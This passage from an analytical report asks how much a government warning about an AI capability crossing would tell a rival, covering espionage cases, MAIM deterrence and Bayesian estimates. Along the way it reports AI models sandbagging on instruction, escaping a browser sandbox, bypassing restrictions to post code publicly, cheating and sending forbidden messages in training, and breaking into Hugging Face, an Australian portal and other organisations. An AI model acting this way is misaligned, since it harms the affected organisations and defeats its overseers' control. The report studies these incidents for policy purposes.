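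OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two more that nobody had known about. In other trials it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system. OpenAI also disclosed that on 28 August it had restarted a large training run it had paused for safety reasons, so its rivals knew work on a successor was under way.

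If these details had made Chinese analysts 97% sure of the crossing, a warning that confirmed it would have added 0.04 bits of information. A warning could still have added more about other parts of the fact.

| Part of the fact | Public after 7 August | Public after 1 September | What a warning could still have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Possible | Confirmed by OpenAI | The US government's own judgement |
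| Field | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, with examples | Details of the unpatched flaws |
| Level | Possibly Critical | Critical, with test scores | How far above the threshold |
| Date | Tests in early August | No closer date | When the ability first appeared in training |
| Method | Almost nothing | Mention of large reinforcement learning runs | Nearly everything |
| Control | No role in an earlier attack by OpenAI agents; some internal work paused | Results of tests for unauthorised actions | Any incident that OpenAI had not disclosed |

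The US government's judgement would have had some value, because a company about to launch a product gains from claims that it is powerful. Details of the flaws might have been more useful, because Chinese network operators could have used them to protect their systems. China would have learned almost nothing new about the American lead from these details. But until the software's maintainers had fixed the flaws, China could also have used the details to attack others, so a sender would probably have left them out of a warning.

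OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, which let outsiders try it. They could learn less about its cyberattack abilities than about its other abilities, because the company had trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests and limited its most advanced cyber functions to selected testers. To judge its cyberattack abilities, which mattered most, outsiders still depended largely on published scores.

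### What published scores miss

A test score is usually a minimum estimate of a model's ability, because testers may not draw out its best performance. AISI thought it had probably underestimated open models slightly, because it had not tried special techniques to improve their performance. A model might also deliberately underperform. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without detection in tests where people had told it to. This is not evidence that Astra does so unprompted, but it does make a low score weaker evidence of low ability.

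Once a model gets every question on a test right, its score cannot show how much harder a question it could have answered. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claimed 100% on ExploitBench, 99.9% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 and 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics test. If the next model scored 100% on all three, a foreign analyst could not tell from the scores whether it was slightly or vastly better.

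The ARC-AGI-3 score also depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every developer and let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. Its best score was 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long histories. At the "low" setting for reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0% respectively.

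Press coverage made this harder to interpret. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had earned its score on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* made the same comparison but then pointed out this difference. With both models on the standard harness, the improvement was 55 percentage points instead of 92. A foreign analyst who relied on the headlines would have overestimated the improvement. An official message with the right comparison would have given the analyst new information and lowered the estimate, which, if anything, would have weakened the case for racing.

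METR's time horizons become imprecise for the most capable models, where they would be most useful. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Even below that limit, the estimates depend on how long each task takes a human, which is uncertain. METR (2026) calculated in March that correcting for such errors could reduce the horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. METR also publishes results only for public models, and not for all of those; in May it had none for GPT-5.5.

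The biggest limitation is that developers choose what to publish. OpenAI was preparing to sell Astra and said it made the August announcement for transparency. It has been less open about another model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model played a key role in the attack, and that OpenAI has since deactivated it without publicly naming it. Analysts with only public sources would know that this model existed and what it helped to do, but would have no scores or system card for judging what else it could do.

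## The view that rivals already know: spying, hiring and satellite images

Published tests and access to released models leave large gaps in what a rival can learn about how a laboratory built a model and what it has but has not announced. Anyone who believes that rivals already know the contents of a warning has to assume that they learn much about both from spies, recruits and satellites.

### MAIM and the need to see a rival's project

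Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a theory of deterrence on a similar assumption in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that no major power would let a rival build an AI system that gave the rival lasting dominance or might escape the rival's control. The major power would sabotage the project first, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage states from starting one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states threaten to disable a project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in the nuclear doctrine.

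The paper describes a series of increasingly severe actions. A state begins with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, such as having an insider tamper with training data. It next escalates to open cyberattacks on power and cooling, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Every later step depends on espionage, because a state cannot sabotage a project without knowing that the project exists, where it is and roughly how far it has got.

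Hendrycks and colleagues thought that this knowledge was easy to obtain. To spy on most AI companies, they wrote, a state needs only "a Slack or iPhone zero-day software exploit", which takes advantage of a flaw in the workplace messaging service or phone that is unknown to its maker. They also thought that a hypothetical US government project in a desert compound would be "easily observed by satellite". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, added that security at most laboratories was "remarkably lax", which left their information open to well-resourced nations.

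If they are right, a government with good spies would learn little from a warning, even about unreleased models. This would also weaken a second objection to warnings, suggested by MAIM, that a recipient that learns of a dangerous lead might respond with sabotage instead of a sprint. If its spies had already discovered the lead, the warning would not create that danger.

Neither text offers much evidence that spying is easy. A zero-day would give an intelligence agency many messages, but its analysts would still have to find and understand the few that mattered. *Superintelligence Strategy* also expresses less confidence elsewhere, listing the surveillance of rival AI projects among the "wicked" problems, which have no clean solution, and recommending inspections so that states "need not rely on espionage alone".

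### Two prosecutions

The public evidence of spying on American AI companies comes largely from the courts. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. Over the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then began setting up his own. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

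A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reported. The theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The Justice Department has appealed to restore the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding has appealed his conviction.

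The case is good evidence that one employee can take a great deal from a leading AI company over many months, but it does little to show that the Chinese government knows what American models can do. The files described Google's chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together and the network cards that connect them. This information concerns only one of the six parts of a capability crossing, the method, and only one aspect of that, the machinery used for training. Nobody could have learned from the files whether any Google model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

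It is also unclear how much of the material reached Beijing. Prosecutors presented evidence that Ding meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government, but that evidence does not show that either received the files. Chhabria's ruling does not settle this, because it concerned what Ding knew and intended, and a government can obtain stolen files without the thief's help.

The second case involves information much closer to what a warning would contain. On 30 September 2026, staff at OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had installed it about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives often used the room to discuss the company's unpublished technical progress, its capabilities and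 its dealings with government. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and had no permission to attend meetings there.

Prosecutors later said, in a filing of 23 November, that they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he had sorted the files by date and subject, made AI transcripts of some and uploaded at least some to Dropbox. Prosecutors also said he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government.

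None of this is proven. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government. The indictment charges him with intercepting conversations, not with economic espionage or theft of trade secrets (Tom's Hardware, *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*, 2026). *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reported his release later that week.

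If the prosecutors' account is accurate, though, this is the kind of source that would make a warning redundant. Recordings of OpenAI's executives in September, when GPT-6 Astra was released, could have covered the model's true level, problems with controlling it and what the company had told officials in Washington. An eavesdropper might even have learned things that the US government, as the sender of a warning, did not know. But there is no public evidence that any government heard the recordings, and the case concerns Saudi Arabia's government, not China's.

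Two cases cannot show how much spying takes place. Prosecutors can charge only people who get caught, and a counterintelligence service that finds a foreign agent may prefer to watch him rather than have him arrested. Public cases therefore give a minimum for the amount of spying. They may also be a poor guide to what the most successful spies collect, since those spies are the least likely to appear in court.

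### How secure the laboratories are

The OpenAI case is also a small test of Hendrycks and Khoja's claim about lax security. Staff found the device within about two days, which suggests that someone was looking. But if the recordings cover all of September, the eavesdropping began weeks before that device was in place and went unnoticed.

Jason Ross Arnold, a critic of MAIM, agrees with its defenders on this point. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he called security "shockingly lax", even at the largest and most established laboratories, though he saw some signs of improvement. Agreement between opponents makes the claim somewhat more credible. However, the two essays, from August and September 2025, offer general judgements instead of measurements, and neither reports the result of an attempted break-in.

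What a rival learns through poor security depends on what it steals. It might learn from stolen messages that a model exists and that its developers are worried about it. With stolen weights, it could test the model in any field it liked, without the developer's restrictions on ordinary users. A warning could then add almost nothing about how capable the model is, though it could still add something about control. The MAIM paper's example of an escalation ladder places stealing weights among acts of covert sabotage, one step above ordinary espionage.

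### What recruits carry with them

A company can also learn what a rival knows by hiring the people who know it. Unlike a stolen file, an engineer can explain why one approach failed and another worked. Much of this knowledge is ordinary professional skill that no court would treat as a secret. Of the covert or half-covert sources, hiring is therefore the most likely to reveal a rival's methods, which system cards disclose least about.

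Ding's career shows how hiring and theft can overlap. A Chinese company offered him a senior post several months after he began copying files. He later told potential investors in his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, that the company had experience with Google's computing platform and would "just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to an indictment quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In late 2023 he applied to a government-backed "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of China's programmes to encourage skilled people to come and work there. An intelligence service could learn a good deal from such applications, because candidates have an incentive to describe what they know.

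They also have reason to exaggerate. An engineer who wants funding gains nothing by admitting that he worked on a small part of a large system. Ding worked on Google's computing infrastructure, so rivals would have learned little about the dangerous abilities of Google's models even from an honest account.

Recruits' knowledge also goes out of date. Someone who left a laboratory in January knows what it could do then and perhaps what it planned for the spring. If the laboratory finds in August that a new model has crossed a threshold, the former employee can at best say that the result was likely. A friend who still works there could say more, but getting information that way is closer to spying than to hiring.

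A government could reduce these losses by excluding foreigners from sensitive projects, but it would also lose researchers it needs. Hendrycks and colleagues, discussing a possible US government project to build superintelligence, noted that a large fraction of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. The United States therefore depends on a workforce with many personal and professional links to China. This is not evidence that any of these researchers would spy, but some knowledge will travel through those links without anyone stealing it.

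### Data centres seen from above

Satellites let a rival see the data centres where companies train and run AI models, which developers cannot easily hide. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest are so big and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, and the MAIM paper estimates that building underground would take three to five times as long. A government that photographs a site every few weeks can watch the halls, cooling equipment and power lines go up, often long before anyone trains a model there.

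An analyst can estimate how much electricity a data center uses from the size of its cooling and power equipment, and then estimate how many chips it holds. For example, if a site draws 500 megawatts and each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, needs 2 kilowatts, the site holds about 250,000 chips. (These figures are invented.) But the analyst does not know how the company uses the chips. It might use anywhere from a tenth to nine-tenths of them to train one model, and the rest for other work such as answering customers' questions, so the estimate of the computing power behind that model is uncertain by a factor of nine.

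Even an exact figure for computing power would not show what a model can do, since that also depends on its data and training techniques. Satellite images cannot show whether a model can break into a hospital network or has evaded its operators.

Satellite images can be more useful when combined with other sources. Files like those Ding took, which described how Google's chips and systems worked, could help an analyst use the size of a Google building to better estimate its computing power. A recruit might know which building a company uses for training. Combining these sources would mostly reveal a project's methods and scale.

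### How much would be left for a warning to add

It is possible to estimate how far sources like these would reduce the information in a warning. Bayes' rule takes a simple form when one writes beliefs as odds. For a piece of evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(\text{crossing} \mid E)}{P(\text{no crossing} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{crossing})}{P(\text{no crossing})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{crossing})}{P(E \mid \text{no crossing})}$$

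The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the evidence is if a crossing has happened than if it has not. A ratio near 1 means the evidence hardly changes the odds that a crossing has happened.

The doubtful recipient in the earlier example starts out 20% sure that a laboratory has crossed the threshold. Suppose its satellites photograph a very large new data centre. It would expect to see one in 90% of cases where a laboratory had crossed the threshold, but also in 60% of cases where none had, so the ratio is only 1.5. A spy inside the laboratory who reports a crossing in 80% of cases where one has happened and in 10% where none has would provide much stronger evidence, with a ratio of 8. The table shows the recipient's belief after each kind of evidence, and what it would then gain from a truthful warning that it fully believed.

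| Evidence already held | Belief in a crossing | Gain from a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2.32 bits |
| Data-centre image | 27% | 1.87 bits |
| One spy's report | 67% | 0.58 bits |
| Image and one spy's report | 75% | 0.42 bits |
| Reports from two independent spies | 94% | 0.09 bits |

These figures are also invented, but the pattern would hold even if they changed quite a lot. A rival that has only the satellite image would still learn most of what the warning contains, while one with reports from two good spies would learn almost nothing new. If both spies got their story from the same engineer, however, the rival's belief would stay at 67%.

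The defenders' case therefore depends much more on human sources and computer intrusion than on satellites. The table covers only whether a crossing has happened, and a spy who was right about that might still know nothing about the field or about whether the system was under control.

### The dispute over observability

Arnold accepted much of MAIM's reasoning and thought it a useful start, but he doubted that the United States and China could observe each other well enough to make it work. He worried that a government could miss a real advance, or mistake normal activity for a threat and attack without cause.

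Arnold's most basic objection is that governments may watch the wrong things. He thinks the MAIM paper, which gives no list of what to monitor, relies too heavily on computing power, chips and data centres. New algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter just as much, and they are far harder to see. He imagined American analysts watching China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. They could also miss a powerful new model design because it required no new construction.

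Arnold also thought there might be too little time, because AI progress can come in bursts and intelligence services need time to collect reports and argue about what they mean. If a laboratory made a breakthrough and used it within days, a rival might not understand what had happened until it was over. Hendrycks and Khoja, answering a similar point from David Abecassis, another critic, replied that most projections put the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months to years. That may be long enough for sabotage, but whether a warning tells a rival anything new depends on what spies can report in a much shorter time. In Astra's case, OpenAI published its first conclusion within about a day, and a spy would have had to report very quickly to make an official message sent the same evening redundant.

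The work is also scattered across many laboratories. Arnold counted at least a dozen developing frontier models in the United States, some of them spread over many sites, and others in Europe. A rival with an excellent source at one laboratory could know nothing about a crossing at another. The MAIM paper suggests that AI systems might one day inspect projects without revealing their secrets, which could help if development became less centralised. Arnold objected that these tools did not yet exist and might arrive too late.

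Finally, Arnold argued that spying can escalate a rivalry, because the access that lets a government monitor a project may also let it copy the project. A government that discovers a spy cannot easily tell whether he was there to monitor or to copy. Each side therefore has reason to increase secrecy and counterespionage, and perhaps to spread false reports that understate its progress, which would make observation even less reliable. Washington and Moscow tacitly allowed each other some spying during the Cold War, but Arnold did not think anyone could count on Washington and Beijing to do the same.

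The aftermath of the Ding case gives this last objection some support. On 19 October 2026, less than a month after the two governments had agreed to set up their AI incident channel, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures". The ministry also denied that China's achievements in AI had anything to do with stolen trade secrets. This dispute was over trade and stayed well short of sabotage, but it arose from files about chips. The US would probably respond more strongly if it discovered a Chinese spy with recordings of a laboratory's most dangerous work.

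Hendrycks and Khoja answered Arnold in September 2025. They agreed that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but said this was true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argued that states will spy on each other and consider sabotage regardless, and that MAIM would at least add agreed escalation steps, regular talks about red lines and, in time, verification. They made the same reply to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who had warned that a state might attack too early based on poor intelligence.

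This is a reasonable defence of MAIM, but it does not answer Arnold's practical questions. Hendrycks and Khoja do not say which signs of progress a government should trust or how it could watch a dozen laboratories at once. Verification might help, but two governments would first have to agree on it, and until then they would depend on spying, which may be unreliable.

Their reply also weakens the case that warnings reveal little. In the same essay, they describe the laboratories' information as open to well-resourced nations but accept that poor visibility could push states into miscalculation. Both can be true if governments can steal a great deal but miss or misunderstand the facts that matter most. A warning could then tell a rival something important even if its spies had been inside the laboratory for years.

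MAIM also requires stronger evidence than the claim that warnings tell rivals little. A government should be very sure before it attacks a data centre, but a warning can add little even if its recipient was much less sure beforehand, as the 94% in the table shows. Even if Arnold's objections defeat MAIM, therefore, a rival could still usually have a good idea of what a warning would contain.

### The DeepSeek surprise

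The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 is a good test of whether governments really keep track of their rivals. The United States had strong reasons to watch Chinese AI companies, and it had large intelligence services to do so. Yet according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article written soon afterwards, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, as did many leading American developers. DeepSeek claimed that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several tests and that its models had cost far less to develop than comparable American ones.

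DeepSeek surprised American officials even though it was doing much of its work in public. Chinese media had published detailed profiles of the company since 2023, the year it was founded, covering its ambitions and even the size of a new office. Private analysts at SemiAnalysis had written about it several times. Its home city, Hangzhou, ran China's largest subsidy programme for computing power, worth up to 250 million yuan a year. DeepSeek had also released V3, the model before R1, in December.

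The article acknowledges that these signs are easier to pick out in hindsight, given the size of China's technology industry. It is also hard to know what the intelligence agencies had understood, because much of their work is classified. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024, so at least a few people in the US government knew about it. Officials who say they were surprised may be protecting a source or excusing a slow response.

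The most plausible reading is that some people in the government knew part of the story, but it did not reach the people who made decisions. This matters for the definition of added information, because what a government "already knew" is spread across thousands of people, and a fact in an analyst's file is of no use to a minister who never sees it. A warning through an official channel would go to senior officials and require their attention, so they could learn a good deal from it even if somebody three levels below had known it for months.

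Part of the problem was organisational. According to The Cipher Brief, American agencies still devoted most of their collection and analysis to traditional security threats. Their experts also had to go through a long review before contacting people in US industry, because the agencies treated such contact as foreign intelligence collection. Easier contact might have helped, though perhaps not much in this case, because many American developers were surprised too. The article called for regular government assessments of which technologies mattered most and for a stronger centre for economic and technological intelligence.

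Arnold used R1 as evidence for his point about proxies because DeepSeek credited its success partly to better algorithms and said it had needed much less computing power than its American rivals. An analyst who counted only chips and buildings would have underestimated the company. The example is a little weaker now that US agencies have accused DeepSeek of distillation, since some of R1's apparent efficiency may have come from American models. But the distillation, if it happened, would also have been important and invisible to satellites.

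The case is a limited test because it concerns a commercial model, not a dangerous capability that a government was trying to hide. US agencies may also have watched Chinese laboratories more closely since then. The case shows only how well Americans observed a Chinese company, and Chinese intelligence services may have been much better informed about OpenAI.

### Which side can see more

Arnold thought in 2025 that they probably were. He believed China had the easier task, because American laboratories were poorly protected and worked in an open society. Chinese laboratories were harder to infiltrate, since the leading companies had close ties to the state and Chinese security services faced few legal limits on domestic surveillance. He thought the main American advantage was that Chinese companies increasingly published their models' weights. The distillation advisory and the Ding case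 are broadly consistent with his view, although American prosecutors and agencies have far more reason to publicise Chinese spying than American spying.

The two governments may therefore have different gaps in their knowledge. American analysts can test a Chinese company's open-weight models thoroughly but may know very little about a stronger model the company has not released. Chinese analysts have less access to the best American models but may have better sources on what American laboratories are working on and how.

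A Chinese warning about an unreleased model would then probably give the other side more new information than an American one, because Beijing may already know part of what American officials worry about revealing. This could make reciprocity difficult. If both governments promised to report when their models crossed the same kinds of capability thresholds, China might reasonably think it was giving more new information than it received.

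## The view that the important facts stay inside the laboratories

From released models, system cards and stolen files, a rival learns mostly about a laboratory's finished work. But for weeks or months before a release, a model usually runs only on its developer's servers, and only the staff and a few outside testers know what it can do. The opposing view is that the most important facts belong to this period. Even a rival that read every system card on the day it came out could have learned a great deal from a warning sent a month earlier.

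### What outsiders are least likely to know

Outsiders learn about an unreleased model mainly from what its developer chooses to tell them. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company announced around May 2026 that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. A foreign analyst could conclude that the model was very good at mathematics, but could not test it on other tasks, such as finding flaws in software.

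Even after a model is released, it is hard for outsiders to learn what it can do without its safeguards. Customers use a version trained to refuse harmful requests, while the developer also keeps a "helpful-only" version without this training to test how dangerous the model could be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company withheld from general release, includes tests of this kind for chemical and biological weapons. Mythos was the first model to come close to leading experts at both designing biological sequences and predicting what they do. Rivals could read this result in April but could not check it. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

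How much AI speeds up AI research may be the hardest fact to judge from outside a laboratory. If models do a growing share of a laboratory's research, its lead could widen faster than its past releases suggest. Anthropic reported that Mythos had improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend, but attributed the extra gains to something other than AI-accelerated research. It concluded that Mythos had not crossed its threshold of compressing two years of progress into one, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Part of its evidence on the model's abilities came from staff reports, which it called inherently subjective. A rival could measure the jump from published scores, but would find it much harder to work out the cause. This matters in a race because a jump that came from AI-accelerated research is more likely to lead to another.

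Bad results from safety checks can also stay inside a company, sometimes without its own managers seeing them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several research models that the company began training in May and June and did not intend to release. One of them, Internal Model 1, was the main cause of the July attack on Hugging Face. When staff reviewed a training run that had contributed to this model, they found that elaborate cheating and forbidden messages between agents had both become more common as training went on. OpenAI published this on 26 August, more than three months after an agent left the first such message.

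A foreign government might most want to know about loss of control in internal use. The OpenAI model that disproved the conjecture could work unattended for very long periods. While a limited group of staff were using it, the model did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught, including getting around restrictions that earlier models had accepted. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, began to monitor whole sessions instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. It disclosed all this on 20 July, several weeks after access had resumed. Foreign governments that relied on public sources therefore learned of the problem only after OpenAI believed it was under control.

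One of these failures left a public trace. The model had found a faster way to train a small language model and was instructed to post the result only on the company's internal Slack. Instead, it got past its restrictions and posted the result on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. OpenAI quickly took the post down, but other people working on the same public challenge had already seen it, and at least six later record submissions cited it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of them during an outside evaluation. These outsiders had a piece of the unreleased model's method, which is usually the most closely guarded part of a capability crossing. But they could not tell from the technique that the model had broken its restrictions to publish it.

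### Claude Mythos Preview, from first use to announcement

Most models have no public date from which to count how long an ability stayed secret, but Mythos does. Anthropic made an early version available for internal use on 24 February 2026. Worrying signs during training had led the company to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. In tests, Mythos found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and built working attacks on them without human help.

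An outsider would have had trouble guessing this in early March. The most capable model covered in Anthropic's latest Risk Report, its regular publication on the dangers of its models, was Claude Opus 4.6. An analyst could have extended the trend in published scores, but the estimate would probably have been too low because Mythos was above the trend.

The secret came out by accident on 26 March, when Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store. In the draft, Anthropic named the model, described it as larger than any earlier Claude model, and claimed that it was "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It also said that training was complete and that defenders would get access first. The company confirmed that it was testing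 a new model with a few customers and called it a "step change", particularly in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity.

Anthropic announced Mythos officially on 7 April, with a system card of more than 200 pages.

| Date in 2026 | Days since first internal use | What outsiders could know | What a warning could have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 0 | Nothing specific about the model | Its existence, field and level |
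| 26 March | 30 | Its name, the field and Anthropic's claim of a large lead | Test results, and what it could attack |
| 7 April | 42 | Detailed results, including attacks on major operating systems and browsers | Method, and details of unfixed flaws |

A warning that such a model existed would therefore have been news for at most 30 days. Without the leak, that period would probably have lasted 12 days longer, until the announcement. But the 30 days count from 24 February, when wide internal use began, and Anthropic has not said when its tests showed the full extent of the model's hacking abilities. If that took two weeks, a warning about those abilities could have been news for only about 16 days.

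Some outsiders also knew about the model before the public did. Anthropic's early customers had it by 26 March, and the company gave it to outside groups, including unnamed government organisations, for testing before the announcement. If one of those organisations was American, the US government had something to warn about while the model was still secret.

A warning would have given a rival much less new information after the leak. Suppose the leak and Anthropic's confirmation raised a rival's estimate of the probability that such a model existed from 20% to 90%, the two starting points in the earlier example. A warning would then have added 2.3 bits on 25 March but only 0.15 bits two days later.

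The short period also limits how much a warning could have helped a rival to race. A warning sent on the first day would have given China at most 42 days' notice before Anthropic's public announcement. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier, so an extra six weeks would have been useful to a country trying to catch up, but hardly decisive. Six weeks could have helped network defenders more, but only if the sender was willing to name the software at risk.

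Mythos also shows a problem with tying warnings to thresholds set in advance. Anthropic withheld the model largely because of its hacking abilities, but noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for catastrophic risks, had not required it to do so. A government that had asked to be warned only about models that crossed one of the policy's thresholds might not have been told about Mythos.

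### Who knew about the 2026 incidents, and when

In 2026, several developers discovered that their models had got into other organisations' systems during internal research or testing. The dates show how long such facts can stay hidden and from whom.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected party knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June, US time | By 12 August | Email sent 10 September, read 11 September | 23 September |
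| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Attack: by 16 July. Source: 20 or 21 July | Attack: 16 July. Source: 21 July |
| Claude models at three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July for two; the third was still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July |
| A fourth Claude case | January | August | Unclear | September |
| Gemini at three companies | May | End of July | Unclear | 18 September |

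In most of these cases, the developer took about two months or more to find out. Hugging Face was the only affected organisation known to have caught an intrusion on its own, and it disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On the same day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI too, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI's staff realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident only four days later, when OpenAI asked for help cancelling some stolen passwords and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

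Many of the other cases became known because of this one. Anthropic began to review its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reported that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs, found three intrusions and notified the organisations three days later. The two it could reach had noticed nothing. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that a much larger search, of about 481 million transcripts, found a fourth case, from January.

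Irregular, an Israeli firm that built the test environments for Anthropic, also tested Google's Gemini. In late July it told Google about three intrusions by Gemini in May. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google decided it did not need to announce them because the model had done no damage, and they became public only when the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* adds that Google notified "authorities" and made sure the three companies knew, but gives no date for either. At least one government may therefore have known about these cases before the public did.

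The Medicare case is the closest of these to an interstate warning, since an American company's agent had entered a foreign government's system. The agent was researching medical spending for OpenAI when it got into the portal and read files that were not public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June in the United States to 10 September in Australia. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least the last 29 of those days and may not have known earlier. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before giving notice, and that it had learned to inform people sooner, even with partial information.

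The warning then moved slowly through the Australian government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs its path from documents released in November. OpenAI sent an email at 2:42 a.m. to an address where the public can report security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and told the country's signals intelligence agency that afternoon. The offices of the prime minister and his deputy heard on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI sent the email. So did the AI Safety Institute, the body with the most obvious interest in a misbehaving model.

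These cases count against the assumption that a government will already know about an incident on its own territory. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why government systems had missed the breach. Kwon agreed that it might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Australia learned from that email that the breach had happened, as well as what explained it. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents, and some of them may have been just as unaware.

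But most of these intrusions were small. Services Australia rated the Medicare breach as low impact, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records. The attack on Hugging Face was much larger, and Hugging Face noticed it within days. A ministry of defence also watches its networks more closely than an agency watches a statistics page. If governments use the US-China channel only for grave incidents, recipients will more often have already noticed the damage and will mainly need to learn who or what caused it.

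Facts about control also seem to stay secret for longer than facts about capability. Mythos stayed secret for 30 days after its first wide internal use, and within about a day of concluding that Astra might have reached its "Critical" level, OpenAI disclosed this. But the public waited months to hear about most of the intrusions. This may be partly because a company can gain customers by announcing a powerful model but not by announcing that it lost control of one. The difference gives some support to the defenders' claim that a warning can reveal more about a danger than about the sender's lead. However, the comparison includes only secrets that came out, and a laboratory could have a far more capable model that no leak, launch or accident has yet revealed.

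### What laboratories have to tell governments

A government can warn another country only about what it knows, and it usually knows only what a private laboratory has reported about events inside it. Some domestic reporting rules of the kind Triolo called for exist, but lawmakers did not write them to support warnings between countries, and they mostly concern harm that has already happened.

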